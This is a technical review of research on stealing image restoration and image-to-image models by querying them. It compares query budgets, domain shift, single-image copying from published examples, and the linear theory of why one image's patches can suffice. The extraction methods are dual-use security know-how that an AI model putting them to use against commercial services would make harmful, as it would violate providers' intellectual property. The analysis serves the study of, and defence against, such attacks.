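For their super-resolution test, Mi and colleagues used Real-ESRGAN, a publicly available model trained on three collections of photographs. The queries were 2,000 frames of 256×256 pixels from Japanese animated films. Mi and colleagues shrank each frame to a quarter of its width and height and enlarged it again with bicubic interpolation, which left it blurry at its original size.

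Mi and colleagues compared their method with that of Szyller and colleagues on the same queries. Fidelity was 27.89 dB for the earlier method and 29.73 dB for theirs, a difference of 1.84 dB, although they report it as 2.16 dB in their text. The improvement reduces the pixel error by about a fifth, from roughly 10 levels to 8. Both errors are still well above the limit of 5 levels that Spingarn and Michaeli set.

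The test images were 200 other frames from the same anime collection, so the copy was both trained and tested on anime. The only mismatch was between those frames and the photographs used to train the victim, and fidelity depends on how closely the copy matches the victim's output, not on how well the victim handles anime. The experiment therefore can't show whether the copy would match the victim on photographs, which are presumably what most customers of such a model would send. The extra 1.84 dB probably reflects better training in general more than tolerance of domain shift. The horse-to-zebra and Van Gogh experiments test tolerance better, because there Mi and colleagues used the victim's own test images.

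In the supplement, Mi and colleagues also gave the earlier method about twice as many queries. The table shows fidelity, measured by FID for the two style-transfer tasks (lower is better) and by PSNR for super-resolution (higher is better).

| Task (Mi and colleagues) | Earlier method | Earlier method, about twice the queries | New training, original queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse to zebra, FID | 75.65 | 59.96 | 57.87 |
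| Photograph to Van Gogh, FID | 59.83 | 64.27 | 59.09 |
| Super-resolution, PSNR (dB) | 27.89 | 28.56 | 29.88 |

Mi and colleagues infer that domain shift limits how much an attacker can gain by sending more images. The Van Gogh copy did get worse when the queries doubled from 2,000 to 4,000, but with only one value per setting, this could be chance. In the horse-to-zebra task, however, increasing the queries from 2,623 to 5,372 produced nearly nine-tenths of the gain from the new training. More queries also improved the super-resolution result by 0.67 dB.

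The super-resolution figures are also inconsistent. With the same number of queries, the new method scores 29.88 dB here and 29.73 dB in the main results. That gap is minor, but its LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference, is reported as both 0.077 and 0.141. The earlier method scored 0.080 with 4,000 queries. On this measure, the new training does slightly better than doubling the queries if 0.077 is right, but much worse if 0.141 is right.

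Mi and colleagues tested their two changes separately only on the horse-to-zebra task. The wavelet term alone lowered the fidelity FID from 75.65 to 68.01, sharpness-aware minimization alone lowered it to 70.72, and the two together lowered it to 57.87. Both changes apparently help in that task, and their combined gain is larger than the sum of their separate gains. For super-resolution, it is unknown which of them produced the gain.

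They also attacked three commercial cartoon filters, two for faces from Imglarger and one for landscapes from Baidu. The new training improved the fidelity FID for all three, from 63.2 to 59.6, from 60.9 to 51.7 and from 68.6 to 64.7. This shows the attack can work on a service whose internals the attacker has never seen. However, none of the filters restores images, and FID is a rough measure with only 150 to 200 test pictures per filter.

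### Separating the queries from the training

Neither paper compares ways of choosing queries at a fixed budget. Szyller and colleagues varied the number of images but always drew them at random from one suitable collection per task. Mi and colleagues varied the training and, in the supplement, the number of images. Testing whether the victim's domain matters would require sending equal numbers of photographs and anime frames to the same victim, training the copies identically, and evaluating each copy on both kinds of image.

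Without such a test, gains from better training can be mistaken for gains from better queries. In their main comparison, Mi and colleagues use the same 2,000 frames as the earlier method and change only how they are used, so the apparent increase in what the copy learns per query does not come from better query selection. In their guidelines for evaluating attacks on classifiers, Oliynyk and colleagues recommend testing each component of an attack on its own, including a comparison of optimized queries with unoptimized ones.

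Comparing the two papers with each other would be worse still, because their victims, copies and test pictures all differ. The same basic method reached a fidelity of 24.74 dB with photographs sent to a photo-trained victim, and 27.89 dB with anime frames sent to another photo-trained victim. The higher figure does not establish that mismatched queries work better. Animated films also contain large areas of flat colour, where a copy can easily score well.

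Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) ran a cleaner experiment on classifiers in *Attackers Can Do Better*. They attacked three classifiers trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, using queries from CIFAR-10 itself, from CINIC-10 (a more varied collection with the same ten classes) and from a set of images they generated with a text-to-image model. They kept the copy's architecture and the budgets the same. The table shows the copy's agreement with one of the victims, in per cent.

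| Source of queries (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber) | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 45,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.5 | 91.0 | 93.4 |
| CINIC-10 | 71.5 | 84.7 | 89.6 |
| Generated images | 66.3 | 73.4 | 77.3 |

The three image sources ranked in the same order for all three victims at all five query budgets tested. A thousand images from the victim's own collection produced a better copy than 45,000 generated ones. The choice of source also mattered more than how images were selected within it. At 10,000 queries, active learning on the generated images raised agreement with this victim by about 5 points, while switching to CINIC-10 raised it by about 11 points.

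Oliynyk and colleagues also explain why an earlier comparison reached the opposite conclusion. In *Copycat CNN* (Correia-Silva and colleagues, 2018), unrelated images sometimes produced better copies than images from the victim's domain. For CIFAR-10, however, the attack with unrelated images used 3.4 million queries, while the attack with images from the victim's domain used only 269,000.

An attacker can still learn something from images that are very different from the victim's domain. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports an attack that queried a tissue-image classifier with images from substantially different collections, one of them consisting of everyday photographs. The copies reached 37% to 40% accuracy, compared with about 11% for random guessing among the nine tissue types.

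It is uncertain how far any of this carries over to restoration. A classifier must recognize what a picture shows, so a copy trained without pictures of horses is unlikely to learn how the victim labels them. A denoiser or a super-resolution model mostly responds to edges, textures and damage, and the same edges appear in pictures of almost anything. The subject of the queries may therefore matter much less than for classifiers. In blind restoration, the type and strength of the damage may matter more.

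## Using a single query image

If a restoration model responds mostly to edges, textures and damage, an attacker may not need thousands of suitable pictures. In *Stealing Image-to-Image Translation Models With a Single Query*, Spingarn Eliezer and Michaeli (2024) gave the victim model one randomly chosen picture and trained the copy on nothing else. In most of their tests with a fixed degradation, the copy returned almost the same images as the victim, which they attribute to the many small patches in a picture.

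If they are right, an attacker gains very little by choosing queries carefully or by collecting many of them.

### A change of attacker

Spingarn and Michaeli published a revised version at WACV 2026, a computer vision conference, under the title *Imitating the Functionality of Image-to-Image Models Using a Single Example*. It keeps most of the restoration experiments but changes the attacker.

In the 2024 version, the attacker sends between one and three pictures to the victim's API and receives 8-bit images without lossy compression. The attacker also knows where the copy will be used and picks queries to match. For example, someone who wants to denoise city scenes would ideally send a city scene with the same level of noise.

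In the revised version of their paper, Spingarn and Michaeli focus on an attacker who sends no queries and works from a published example, which may be a compressed file. This attacker pays nothing and leaves no trace in the provider's records, but the provider decides which pictures to publish and at what size.

The main restoration experiments still use images drawn at random from a standard test set, so they test the 2024 attacker limited to one query. The evidence on published examples comes from a separate set of biological models.

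### One random picture in three sizes

To test the method on BSD100, a set of 100 photographs, Spingarn and Michaeli degraded all the photographs, picked one at random and cropped it to 128×128 or 320×480 pixels. For collections with larger pictures, they also used 512×512. They recorded the victim's output for the crop and trained a copy, starting from random weights, to minimise the squared difference from that output. Training ran for 2,000 passes and took between about 4 and 22 minutes on one graphics card. They then ran both networks on the other 99 photographs and calculated the PSNR between the two sets of outputs. They did this ten times, with a new random photograph each time, and averaged the results. An average above their threshold of 34.15 dB (an error of 5 intensity levels) counted as a success.

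The table gives some of the results for non-blind restoration. EDSR, SRGAN and DnCNN are convolutional networks, while SwinIR, Restormer and Uformer also use attention.

| Task | Victim | Test photographs | 128×128 (dB) | 320×480 (dB) | 512×512 (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-resolution | EDSR | DIV2K | 36.50 | 38.87 | 48.47 |
| Super-resolution | SwinIR | BSD100 | 31.45 | 38.79 | – |
| Super-resolution | SRGAN | DIV2K | 33.56 | 35.85 | 38.10 |
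| Denoising | DnCNN | Kodak24 | 33.11 | 36.54 | 42.80 |
| Denoising | Restormer | Kodak24 | 35.55 | 37.01 | 46.42 |
| Defocus deblurring | Uformer | BSD, blurred | 38.58 | 45.23 | – |
| Defocus deblurring | Restormer | BSD, blurred | 37.56 | 42.58 | – |

The full results cover twelve victims in 27 combinations of victim and test set. With a 128×128 crop, 16 of the 27 averages pass the threshold. With 320×480 pixels, 24 pass, and one of the other three misses by only 0.02 dB. With 512×512 pixels, Spingarn and Michaeli report results for 15 combinations, and all of them pass. For non-blind restoration, these results support the claim that one picture of modest size usually suffices, provided it is not as small as 128×128. The 2024 appendix adds 14 combinations on smaller test sets, and 12 of those pass even at 128×128, but some of the sets are tiny. One has five pictures, which leaves four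 for testing.

One of the three failures at 320×480 may be a typing error. For SwinIR on Urban100, a set of photographs of buildings, Spingarn Eliezer and Michaeli originally reported 35.98, 39.75 and 48.90 dB for the three crop sizes, but the revised paper has 24.44, 31.17 and 34.55 dB. The older figures look more credible because the conference supplement still lists 39.75 dB for the same victim and photographs without a defence. The revised figure for the smallest crop would also mean this victim is harder to copy with a fixed degradation than with a varying one, the reverse of the usual pattern. With the older figures, the counts rise to 17 at 128×128 and 25 at 320×480.

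### How much the size matters

Larger crops nearly always produced better copies. For EDSR on DIV2K, the error fell from about 3.8 levels to 2.9 and then to 1.0 as the crop grew. For SwinIR on BSD100, it fell from 6.8 levels to 2.9, which turned a failed extraction into a successful one. Spingarn and Michaeli saw the same trend when they copied a network with random weights and changed only the size of the picture. They attribute it to larger pictures containing more patches.

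The sizes of the gains are harder to explain by the number of patches. Going from 128×128 to 320×480 multiplies the number of pixels by 9.4, while going from 320×480 to 512×512 multiplies it by only 1.7. If the number of patches were the main cause, the first step should have helped more. But in the 14 combinations that have all three sizes and no disputed figures, the first step raised PSNR by an average of 2.9 dB and the second by 5.1 dB. Something else may have differed between the runs, so the very high scores at 512×512 need to be replicated independently.

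The 34.15 dB threshold also has limits as a test of copying. PSNR averages over pixels, so a copy that is off by 50 levels in 1% of the pixels and perfect elsewhere has a root-mean-square error of exactly 5 levels. If those pixels lie along edges, a customer might notice. Two good denoisers also agree to some extent even when neither copies the other, because both approximate the same average of the possible clean images. Comparing the victim with an independently trained public model would show how much of the fidelity came from copying.

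### Pictures from another collection

The main experiments took the query and the test photographs from the same collection, which is convenient for the attacker. Spingarn and Michaeli also took a 320×480 query from one collection and tested the copy on another. Across super-resolution and denoising, 27 of 28 results passed. The exception, at 33.87 dB, was a copy of SRGAN made using a picture of buildings and tested on the more varied photographs of DIV2K. The four results for one super-resolution victim match those for another to two decimals, probably because of a transcription error, so there may be only 24 separate results.

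This is better evidence on domain shift in restoration than the anime experiment by Mi and colleagues, which used anime for both querying and testing. It suggests that a mismatch between collections of ordinary photographs does little harm. But all the collections contain photographs, and a larger mismatch, such as one between photographs and drawings, could do more harm.

### Copying compared with training from scratch

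Spingarn Eliezer and Michaeli tested on four restoration models whether clean photographs would teach a network as much as the victim's outputs, as they might if restoration were easy to learn. They trained one network on one to three pairs of damaged and clean images, and a copy on the same damaged images with the victim's outputs as targets. They scored both against the true clean images over ten random draws. The copy came close to the victim, which had been trained on a very large dataset, while the network trained on clean images did significantly worse.

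Both networks were trained on the same patches, so the difference must come from the targets. Suppose the victim is the straight line y = 1 + 2x. An attacker who knows it is a line needs only two outputs, 1 at x = 0 and 3 at x = 1. The developer had to find the line from noisy measurements. If the measurements at those two points were 1.3 and 2.8, the line through them would have a slope of 1.5 instead of 2, and the developer would need many more points to average out the noise. Spingarn Eliezer and Michaeli use a cubic curve, which has four coefficients, so four exact outputs determine it. In general, k outputs are enough to determine k parameters.

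In restoration, the noise in the developer's targets is the detail that the degradation destroyed. A network trained on one clean photograph has to reproduce detail it can't predict from the input. A victim model trained with squared error returns roughly the average of the possible clean images. That average depends only on the input, so a copy trained on the victim's outputs can learn it.

A 512×512 colour output has 786,432 values, while many restoration networks have millions of weights, so one output cannot determine all of their weights. But the copy only needs to return images similar to the original model's, and many different sets of weights may do that. The cubic example makes it plausible that a few outputs can be enough, and the experiments provide the evidence that they are enough for real networks.

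An attacker also has better alternatives to copying a model than training on one clean photograph. Anyone can make thousands of training pairs by shrinking public photographs or adding noise to them, and several of the victim models in these experiments are free to download. Copying is more useful where outsiders can't easily make the pairs, as in medical imaging.

### Copies made from published figures

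Pathologists stain tissue with dyes that make particular structures visible. Virtual staining replaces the dye with a model that predicts how the stained tissue would look. The Jones silver stain, for example, takes two to three hours and costs about $30 per slide, according to Spingarn Eliezer and Michaeli, so a model that replaces it has commercial value.

Spingarn Eliezer and Michaeli took one input and its output from a figure in an article about virtual Jones staining of kidney tissue. Pictor Labs, a virtual staining company, cites the article on its website as the science behind its technology. The researchers trained a copy on that pair and tested it on another pair from the same figure. The copy scored 21 dB, and they note that it drew cells with plausible shapes in plausible places.

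This result is much weaker than the restoration results. A PSNR of 21 dB corresponds to an error of about 23 intensity levels, more than four times the limit set for restoration. The score comes from one test pair, whereas the BSD100 results average ten draws with 99 test photographs each. Both pairs came from the same figure, so the test can't show how well the copy would work on tissue prepared in another laboratory. Accuracy also matters here because a pathologist needs to see the cells that are actually there. The experiment shows that a published pair reveals something about the model, but not that an attacker could build a usable replacement from it.

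In the revised paper, Spingarn and Michaeli replaced this case with stronger ones. They used 350×700 examples from Visiopharm's website to copy two models the company sells, one that marks cell nuclei and one that detects tumours. They used examples from published articles to copy a DeePathology model that detects microglia, a type of brain cell, and several research models. Some of the research models take images of tissue stained with haematoxylin and eosin, the most common stain, and predict either another stain, the collagen fibres or the cancerous areas. Spingarn and Michaeli did not know the original models' architectures, so they used a U-Net, a common convolutional design, for every copy.

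They report more than 31 dB for every model in their main comparison. A score of 31 dB corresponds to an error of about 7 levels and would not pass the restoration threshold. For two further stains, the supplement gives averages of 35.58 and 34.69 dB, which both pass. The copies are far closer to their victims than the kidney copy was, but some may not have met the restoration threshold.

When Spingarn and Michaeli had no second image pair, they trained the copy on one half of the picture and tested it on the other half. Both halves have the same tissue, dye and microscope, so a high score shows that the copy works on the rest of the same slide but is little evidence that it would work on another patient's. The test on predicting other stains is more demanding because the original article came with ten example pairs, so they could train on one and test on the rest.

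A photo-restoration company that shows a before-and-after pair on its website may run a similar risk, but these experiments don't measure it because none of the models restores damaged photographs.

### One picture against two thousand

Mi and colleagues reached a fidelity of 29.73 dB with 2,000 queries to a super-resolution model, an error of about 8.3 levels. Spingarn and Michaeli reached 48.47 dB with one 512×512 picture, an error of about 1 level. The 2,000 queries contained 500 times as many pixels as the single picture. The two experiments differ in almost everything that affects the score, so this comparison is not evidence that extra queries are wasted.

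| | 2,000 queries, 29.73 dB | One query, 48.47 dB |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | Real-ESRGAN | EDSR |
| Victim's training loss | Pixel, perceptual and adversarial | Pixel only |
| Domain of the queries | Anime frames, for a victim trained on photographs | A photograph, from the test collection |
| Copy's architecture | Chosen without knowing the victim's | Same as the victim's |
| Copy's training loss | Adversarial framework plus a wavelet term | Squared pixel difference |
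| Test images | 200 other anime frames | Other DIV2K photographs |

Most of these differences probably favour the single query, though the large flat areas in anime may favour Mi and colleagues. A more similar victim narrows the gap but doesn't close it. BSRGAN, like Real-ESRGAN, combines pixel, perceptual and adversarial losses, and its copy, trained on one 512×512 example, scored 41.05 dB.

The attack by Szyller and colleagues is a fairer comparison because it also targeted an SRGAN, involved the same degradation and used a copy whose architecture was closely related to the victim's. Their copy reached a fidelity of 24.74 dB on DIV2K with 2,650 photographs, while Spingarn and Michaeli's reached 33.56 dB with one 128×128 crop and 38.10 dB with one 512×512 crop.

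The two SRGANs came from separate training runs, the test photographs differed, and the score of Szyller and colleagues had a standard deviation of 5 dB. Still, a copy should not learn less from 2,650 suitable photographs than from one small crop, so the gap of almost 9 dB more likely reflects how the copies were trained. A direct test would copy the same victim once with one photograph and once with a thousand, using the squared pixel loss both times. For a victim like EDSR, the extra photographs could make little visible difference, because the error of a copy trained on one picture is already about one level, and part of that comes from rounding both outputs to 8 bits.

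## Why the patches of one image can be enough

If a restoration model is shift-equivariant and has a k×k receptive field, every k×k patch of a query is a training example for the attacker's copy. Whether one image contains enough of them depends on k and on what the patches contain.

### How far restoration models look

Spingarn and Michaeli measured the effective receptive field of several denoisers, many of them with attention, by running each one on two noisy images that differed only by a small change to the centre pixel. They mapped the absolute difference between the two outputs and averaged the maps over the DIV2K test photographs, with noise of standard deviation 25. They conclude that the effective fields are no larger than about 50×50 pixels. This figure is approximate because they read it off a colour map without stating a cut-off.

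Strictly, the test measures how far the influence of one input pixel spreads, while a receptive field is the input area that influences one output pixel. In a shift-equivariant model the two are mirror images, so they have the same width. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) describes how to measure the receptive field directly, using gradients to find how strongly each input pixel affects a chosen value inside the network and averaging the results over many images.

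Earlier theory gives a reason to expect small effective fields. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) found that influence falls off from the centre roughly as a bell curve and covers only a fraction of the formal field. According to *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training* (2022), if every layer averages neighbouring pixels, influence spreads by diffusion. The width of the effective field then grows with the square root of the number of layers, while that of the formal field grows linearly. For example, fifteen layers of 3×3 averaging have a formal field of 31×31, but the central 13×13 pixels carry about 92% of the weight. Trained filters are not plain averages, so this is only a rough guide.

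### Counting the patches

An n×n-pixel image contains (n − k + 1)² overlapping k×k patches. With k = 50, a 128×128 image has 79² = 6,241 patches and a 512×512 image has 463² = 214,369. If the patches cannot overlap, the counts drop to 4 and 100.

The larger number overstates how much independent information the attacker gets, because a patch shares 2,450 of its 2,500 pixels with the patch one step to the side. Patches that don't overlap may also be nearly alike. *Efficient and Training Free Single Image Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that most images contain patches that resemble one another at the same scale and are correlated across scales. The smaller number understates the information. Moving a patch by one pixel changes each pixel's position relative to the centre, and the model may treat the pixel differently there, so even a heavily overlapping patch can add information.

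An experiment by Spingarn and Michaeli also suggests that the number of patches is not what matters most. Their victim was a convolutional network with random weights, and they varied its receptive field from 7×7 to 61×61 by changing the number of layers. They trained a copy of each version on one 320×320 picture, and the copies got better as the receptive field got smaller.

The number of patches can hardly explain this, because it falls by less than a third, from 98,596 to 67,600, when the patches in a 320×320 image grow from 7×7 to 61×61. The number of pixels that can affect one output rises much more, from 49 to 3,721, so the copy has to learn a far more complicated function from somewhat fewer examples.

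Adding layers also adds weights, so Spingarn and Michaeli ran a second test that fixed the receptive field at 31×31 and varied the number of channels. Extra weights made the copies only slightly worse. One weakness of the first test is that the copy's receptive field was 54×54, smaller than those of the largest victims. This may have caused some of the decline at the top of the range.

### Exact outputs and noisy ones

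The cubic curve that Spingarn and Michaeli use as an analogy also illustrates why an attacker should count new equations rather than outputs. Suppose the victim is a curve y = a + bx + cx² + dx³ and returns 1, 2, 9 and 28 at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each output gives a new equation for the coefficients, and the only cubic that satisfies all four is y = 1 + x³, so a fifth output would add nothing. An attacker who instead sends x = 0 a thousand times gets 1 every time and learns only that a = 1.

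Small errors in the outputs can produce larger errors in the fitted curve's predictions. If the last answer were 29 instead of 28, the cubic through the four points would give 237 at x = 6 instead of 217, an error 20 times as large. Averaging reduces random errors only in proportion to the square root of the number of measurements, so a developer with noisy training data needs about a hundred times as much of it for ten times the accuracy.

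### A filter with three weights

The same reasoning applies to patches. As an illustration, take a one-dimensional victim that replaces each value with a weighted sum of three neighbours:

output at i = a · x(i−1) + b · x(i) + c · x(i+1)

The attacker knows this form and wants a, b and c. A signal of five values has three interior positions with a full patch. Leaving out the two ends, where the output depends on how the model pads the signal, three different signals give these results:

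| Signal | Patches | What the outputs determine |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | (1,1,1) three times | a + b + c |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | (1,2,3), (2,3,4), (3,4,5) | a + b + c, and c − a |
| 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | (0,0,1), (0,1,0), (1,0,0) | a, b and c |

Each of the three signals contains three overlapping patches, or one if patches may not overlap. But the constant signal determines one combination of the weights, the ramp determines two, and the single spike determines all three. The ramp's third output is always twice the second minus the first, so the attacker could have predicted it from the first two.

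Whether the patches of one image are enough depends on the rank of the patch matrix, which has one patch per row. The rank is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a weighted sum of the others. It is not determined by the number of different pixel values. The ramp has five values and the spike has two, but a ramp of a thousand values would still have rank two. A 512×512 picture with a perfectly even gradient from dark to light contains 214,369 patches of 50×50, but together they fix only two combinations of the 2,500 weights in a 50×50 linear filter.

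The missing combination can determine whether a filter blurs its input. A filter with weights 0, 1, 0 returns its input unchanged, while one with weights 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 blurs it. Both return 2, 3, 4 on the ramp, so an attacker can't tell from that query which one the victim uses.

Engineers face the same problem when they estimate a machine's behaviour from its responses. They call an input persistently exciting if it varies in enough ways to determine all the parameters they want.

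### The linear theorem

Phuong and Lampert (2019), in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, proved how much data a linear copy needs. Their victim is a classifier with d weights, w*. For an input x it returns the probability σ(w* · x), where σ is a fixed function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. They make several assumptions:

- The n inputs are independent draws from a continuous distribution.
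- The victim returns exact probabilities, not just labels.
- The copy is also linear and starts with all its weights at zero.
- Training minimises cross-entropy, a standard loss for probabilities, in infinitely small steps (gradient flow).

The copy's weights then almost surely converge to

w* if n ≥ d

X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀw* if n < d

X is the matrix whose columns are the inputs. The first line means that the copy becomes identical to the victim after finitely many examples. The second gives the projection of w* onto the span of the inputs, which is the weighted sum of the inputs closest to w*. Each training step adds a weighted sum of the inputs to the copy's weights, so training can only move the weights in directions in this span.

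Suppose the victim is the three-weight filter with weights (0, 1, 0), and the attacker trains a copy on the ramp, with all weights starting at zero. The copy learns the projection of (0, 1, 0) onto the span of the ramp's patches, which is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). It matches the victim exactly on the ramp but blurs any picture with detail in it.

Neural networks usually start from random weights instead of zeros. For linear models that start this way, *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) shows that training closes the gap between the copy's weights and the target model's only within the span of the data. In every other direction, the copy keeps its starting values.

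Spingarn and Michaeli restate the theorem for images. They consider a single-layer linear model with one colour channel, a w×h receptive field and an output the same size as its input. In their version, training on one n×m image almost surely recovers the model exactly if the image has at least as many pixels as the receptive field (wh ≤ nm).

Phuong and Lampert's original proof doesn't directly cover this case, because it assumes independent inputs and cross-entropy loss, while the patches of a picture overlap and Spingarn and Michaeli use squared error. The change of loss doesn't matter in a linear model, because squared error leads to the same projection. The overlap doesn't matter either if the filter and picture are square and the picture is at least as wide as the filter. A single bright pixel in the middle of such a picture would return every weight, so the patches can have full rank.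 It follows that the patches of almost every picture with continuous random pixel values have full rank.

However, the condition wh ≤ nm is too weak for long, thin filters. A filter one pixel high and nine wide has nine weights, and a 3×3 picture has nine pixels, so the condition holds. But no two pixels in that picture are more than two columns apart, so the four outermost weights multiply only padding zeros, and the attacker learns nothing about them.

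The theorem is also a poor guide to how large a query should be. It implies that a 50×50 picture is enough for a 50×50 filter, but such a picture contains only one full patch, and all the other outputs depend on the padding. The picture would have to be at least 99×99 to supply 2,500 equations from full patches alone. In colour, each output channel would have 7,500 weights, more than the 6,241 full patches in a 128×128 picture. Real networks may need fewer equations than this because they build a wide receptive field from many small filters, or more because they are nonlinear.

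Phuong and Lampert also show that, in their linear setting, extra examples never increase the angle between the copy's weights and the victim's. They point out that this does not hold for training on hard labels. If the result carries over to restoration, the dull patches that come with every photograph make the attacker's training somewhat longer but do not make the copy worse.

### Rounding and near-duplicate patches

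Full rank is enough when the outputs are exact, but a service returns 8-bit files. Suppose the victim has weights 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 and the attacker sends the signal 100, 100, 101, 100, 100. Its three patches have full rank. The exact outputs are 100.3, 100.4 and 100.3, and the file stores all three as 100. Weights of 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 or 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 would give the same stored values.

With a stronger spike (100, 100, 200, 100, 100), the outputs are 130, 140 and 130. The file stores these exactly, so the attacker recovers the weights. If a spike rises h levels above its background, rounding can distort the estimated difference between two weights by up to 1/h, which is 1 for the faint spike and 0.01 for the strong one.

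The condition number of the patch matrix measures this sensitivity. It is the ratio of the largest to the smallest change in the outputs that weight changes of equal size can cause. When it is high, some weight changes affect the outputs so little that rounding can hide them. The condition number is 301 for the faint spike and 4 for the strong one.

Sending more near-duplicates may not help. If the faint spike appears a thousand times on the same background, the victim returns 100 every time. Rounding errors average out only when the unrounded outputs fall at different points between whole levels, as they would if the background varied.

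Weights that the query leaves poorly determined do not always reduce fidelity. The blurring copy above has different weights from the victim but matches its output on every ramp. Phuong and Lampert also distinguish closeness in weights from closeness in predictions. The attacker needs a query whose patches span the patterns in the pictures the copy will later process. Ordinary photographs may share most of those patterns, which would help explain why a query from one collection usually worked on another.

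### Resampling, normalisation and attention

The argument so far assumes that the victim model processes every position in the same way and that each output pixel depends only on nearby input pixels. Many restoration networks violate the first assumption because they shrink the image and enlarge it again. If a network shrinks the image fourfold in each direction, it treats two positions alike only when they are a multiple of four pixels apart in each direction. The 214,369 patches of a 512×512 image then fall into 16 groups of about 13,400, each processed slightly differently. Each group still contains many examples, so resampling alone should not stop an attacker.

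A potentially more serious problem is that the victim's output can depend on the whole picture. For example, a victim might rescale the contrast of every picture so that its pixel values have a standard deviation of 60. On a query with a standard deviation of 40, it would multiply contrast by 1.5. A copy that takes only small patches as input would learn from this query to multiply by 1.5 everywhere. On a picture with a standard deviation of 30, the copy's output would have a standard deviation of 45, while the victim's would have 60. The query has hundreds of thousands of patches but provides only one example of how the victim responds to overall contrast.

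The one-pixel test would miss this, because changing a typical pixel in a 512×512 picture by 10 levels changes the standard deviation by only about 0.00004, which would have a practically invisible effect on distant pixels. A small measured field therefore doesn't prove that a model ignores the rest of the picture. In the main restoration experiments, the copy had the victim's architecture, so it already included any such normalisation and did not have to learn it from the query.

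The copies with a different architecture are a harder test. Spingarn and Michaeli copied SwinIR from one 320×480 picture with several designs, most of which lack its attention:

| Victim | Design of the copy | Fidelity (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| SwinIR, super-resolution | SwinIR | 38.79 |
| | EDSR | 37.54 |
| | SRCNN | 34.65 |
| | SRGAN | 29.84 |
| SwinIR, denoising | SwinIR | 38.97 |
| | SCUNet | 34.91 |
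| | DnCNN | 31.87 |

The EDSR copy comes within 1.3 dB of the SwinIR copy, so in that case a network without attention could reproduce nearly everything the victim did. The DnCNN copy is 7.1 dB worse than the SwinIR one, which more than doubles the pixel error. Spingarn and Michaeli describe the effect of a mismatch as typically marginal, but 4 of their 12 mismatched pairs in super-resolution and denoising fall below the 34.15 dB threshold. These designs also differ in size and structure, so the results do not isolate the effect of attention.

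In the supplement, Spingarn and Michaeli also compared the effective receptive fields of victims and copies. The copy's field was sometimes smaller, and the difference was more noticeable in blind restoration. They suspect that one picture is too little to learn relations across the whole image, but report that the smaller field did not affect the quality of the copies. That is plausible for non-blind denoising, because a copy that still matches the victim has lost little by not using distant pixels. It is less convincing for blind restoration, where the copies were generally worse.

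### Nonlinear networks

Phuong and Lampert extend their theorem to networks with several linear layers, provided the starting weights are small and meet some technical conditions. They only hypothesize that similar properties hold for nonlinear networks.

Many restoration networks contain units that set negative values to zero. If a network has no other nonlinearities, it behaves like different linear filters on different patches, depending on which units are active. The attacker therefore needs enough varied patches for each filter. Suppose a victim returns zero for pixel values below 100 and subtracts 100 from higher values. A query with no pixel above 100 gives no information about how the victim treats bright areas, even if the query's patch matrix has high rank.

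Spingarn and Michaeli ran an experiment that separates rank from this kind of coverage, although they do not describe it in those terms. They added noise with a standard deviation of 25 to a constant-colour image and used the result to copy the SCUNet denoiser. The noise makes almost every patch differ from its neighbours by tens of levels, so the patch matrix should have full rank and a low condition number. This would make the image a very good query for a linear victim. The SCUNet copy performed well on this image but generalised poorly to others.

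A likely reason is that the query contained no edges or textures, so the copy had no examples of how the victim preserves them while removing noise. However, this was one query to one model, and Spingarn and Michaeli say that other models did not behave exactly the same way.

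## Whether texture and patch similarity predict a good query

The noisy constant-colour image was a poor query for SCUNet even though it contained thousands of different patches. Photographs also vary in content, and a picture of clear sky has much less in it than one of a crowded street. Spingarn Eliezer and Michaeli tested whether two simple scores, patch entropy and patch similarity, are related to how well a photograph works as the only query. An attacker can calculate both without querying the victim or training a copy.

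### Patch entropy

Patch entropy measures how varied the pixel values are within small patches. For one patch P, the usual formula is

H(P) = −(sum of p_v · log₂ p_v over all pixel values v)

where p_v is the share of the patch's pixels that have the value v. An image's score is the average of H over its patches.

An 8×8 patch has 64 pixels. If they all have the same grey level, the entropy is 0 bits. If they are spread evenly over four grey levels, each p_v is 1/4 and log₂(1/4) is −2, so the entropy is 4 × 1/4 × 2 = 2 bits. If all 64 values differ, each p_v is 1/64 and the entropy is 6 bits, the maximum for a patch of this size.

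Spingarn Eliezer and Michaeli describe the score only in words, as the minimum number of bits needed to encode each patch, averaged over the image, and don't give the patch size. Their scores for ten example photographs range from 2.51 to 5.57, which is consistent with bits per pixel. A patch cannot score more than log₂ of its number of pixels, so greyscale patches must be at least 7×7 to reach 5.57.

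Entropy is only a rough measure of texture because it doesn't depend on how the pixels are arranged or how much they contrast. Shuffling the pixels of a patch leaves its entropy unchanged. A patch that is half black and half white has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does one that is half level 100 and half level 101, although rounding could hide most of the victim's response to the fainter pattern.

### Patch similarity

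Patch similarity measures how much the patches of an image repeat one another. It uses normalised cross-correlation (NCC), which for two patches P and Q with average values P̄ and Q̄ is usually

NCC(P, Q) = sum of (P_i − P̄)(Q_i − Q̄) / √[sum of (P_i − P̄)² × sum of (Q_i − Q̄)²]

The result is 1 when the patches have the same pattern, 0 when their patterns are unrelated and −1 when one is the negative of the other. An image's score is the average over all pairs of patches.

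Suppose an image has three patches of four pixels each: A = (0, 0, 10, 10), B = (100, 100, 120, 120) and C = (0, 10, 0, 10). A and B have an NCC of 1, because they differ only in brightness and contrast. C has an NCC of 0 with both of them. The patch similarity of the image is therefore (1 + 0 + 0) / 3, or about 0.33.

Patch similarity can show redundancy that entropy does not. In a 24×24 picture that gets one level brighter with each column and eight levels brighter with each row, every 8×8 patch has 64 different values, so its entropy is 6 bits, the maximum. But the patches differ only by a constant, so their similarity is 1. As a query to a linear filter, this picture would determine only two combinations of the weights.

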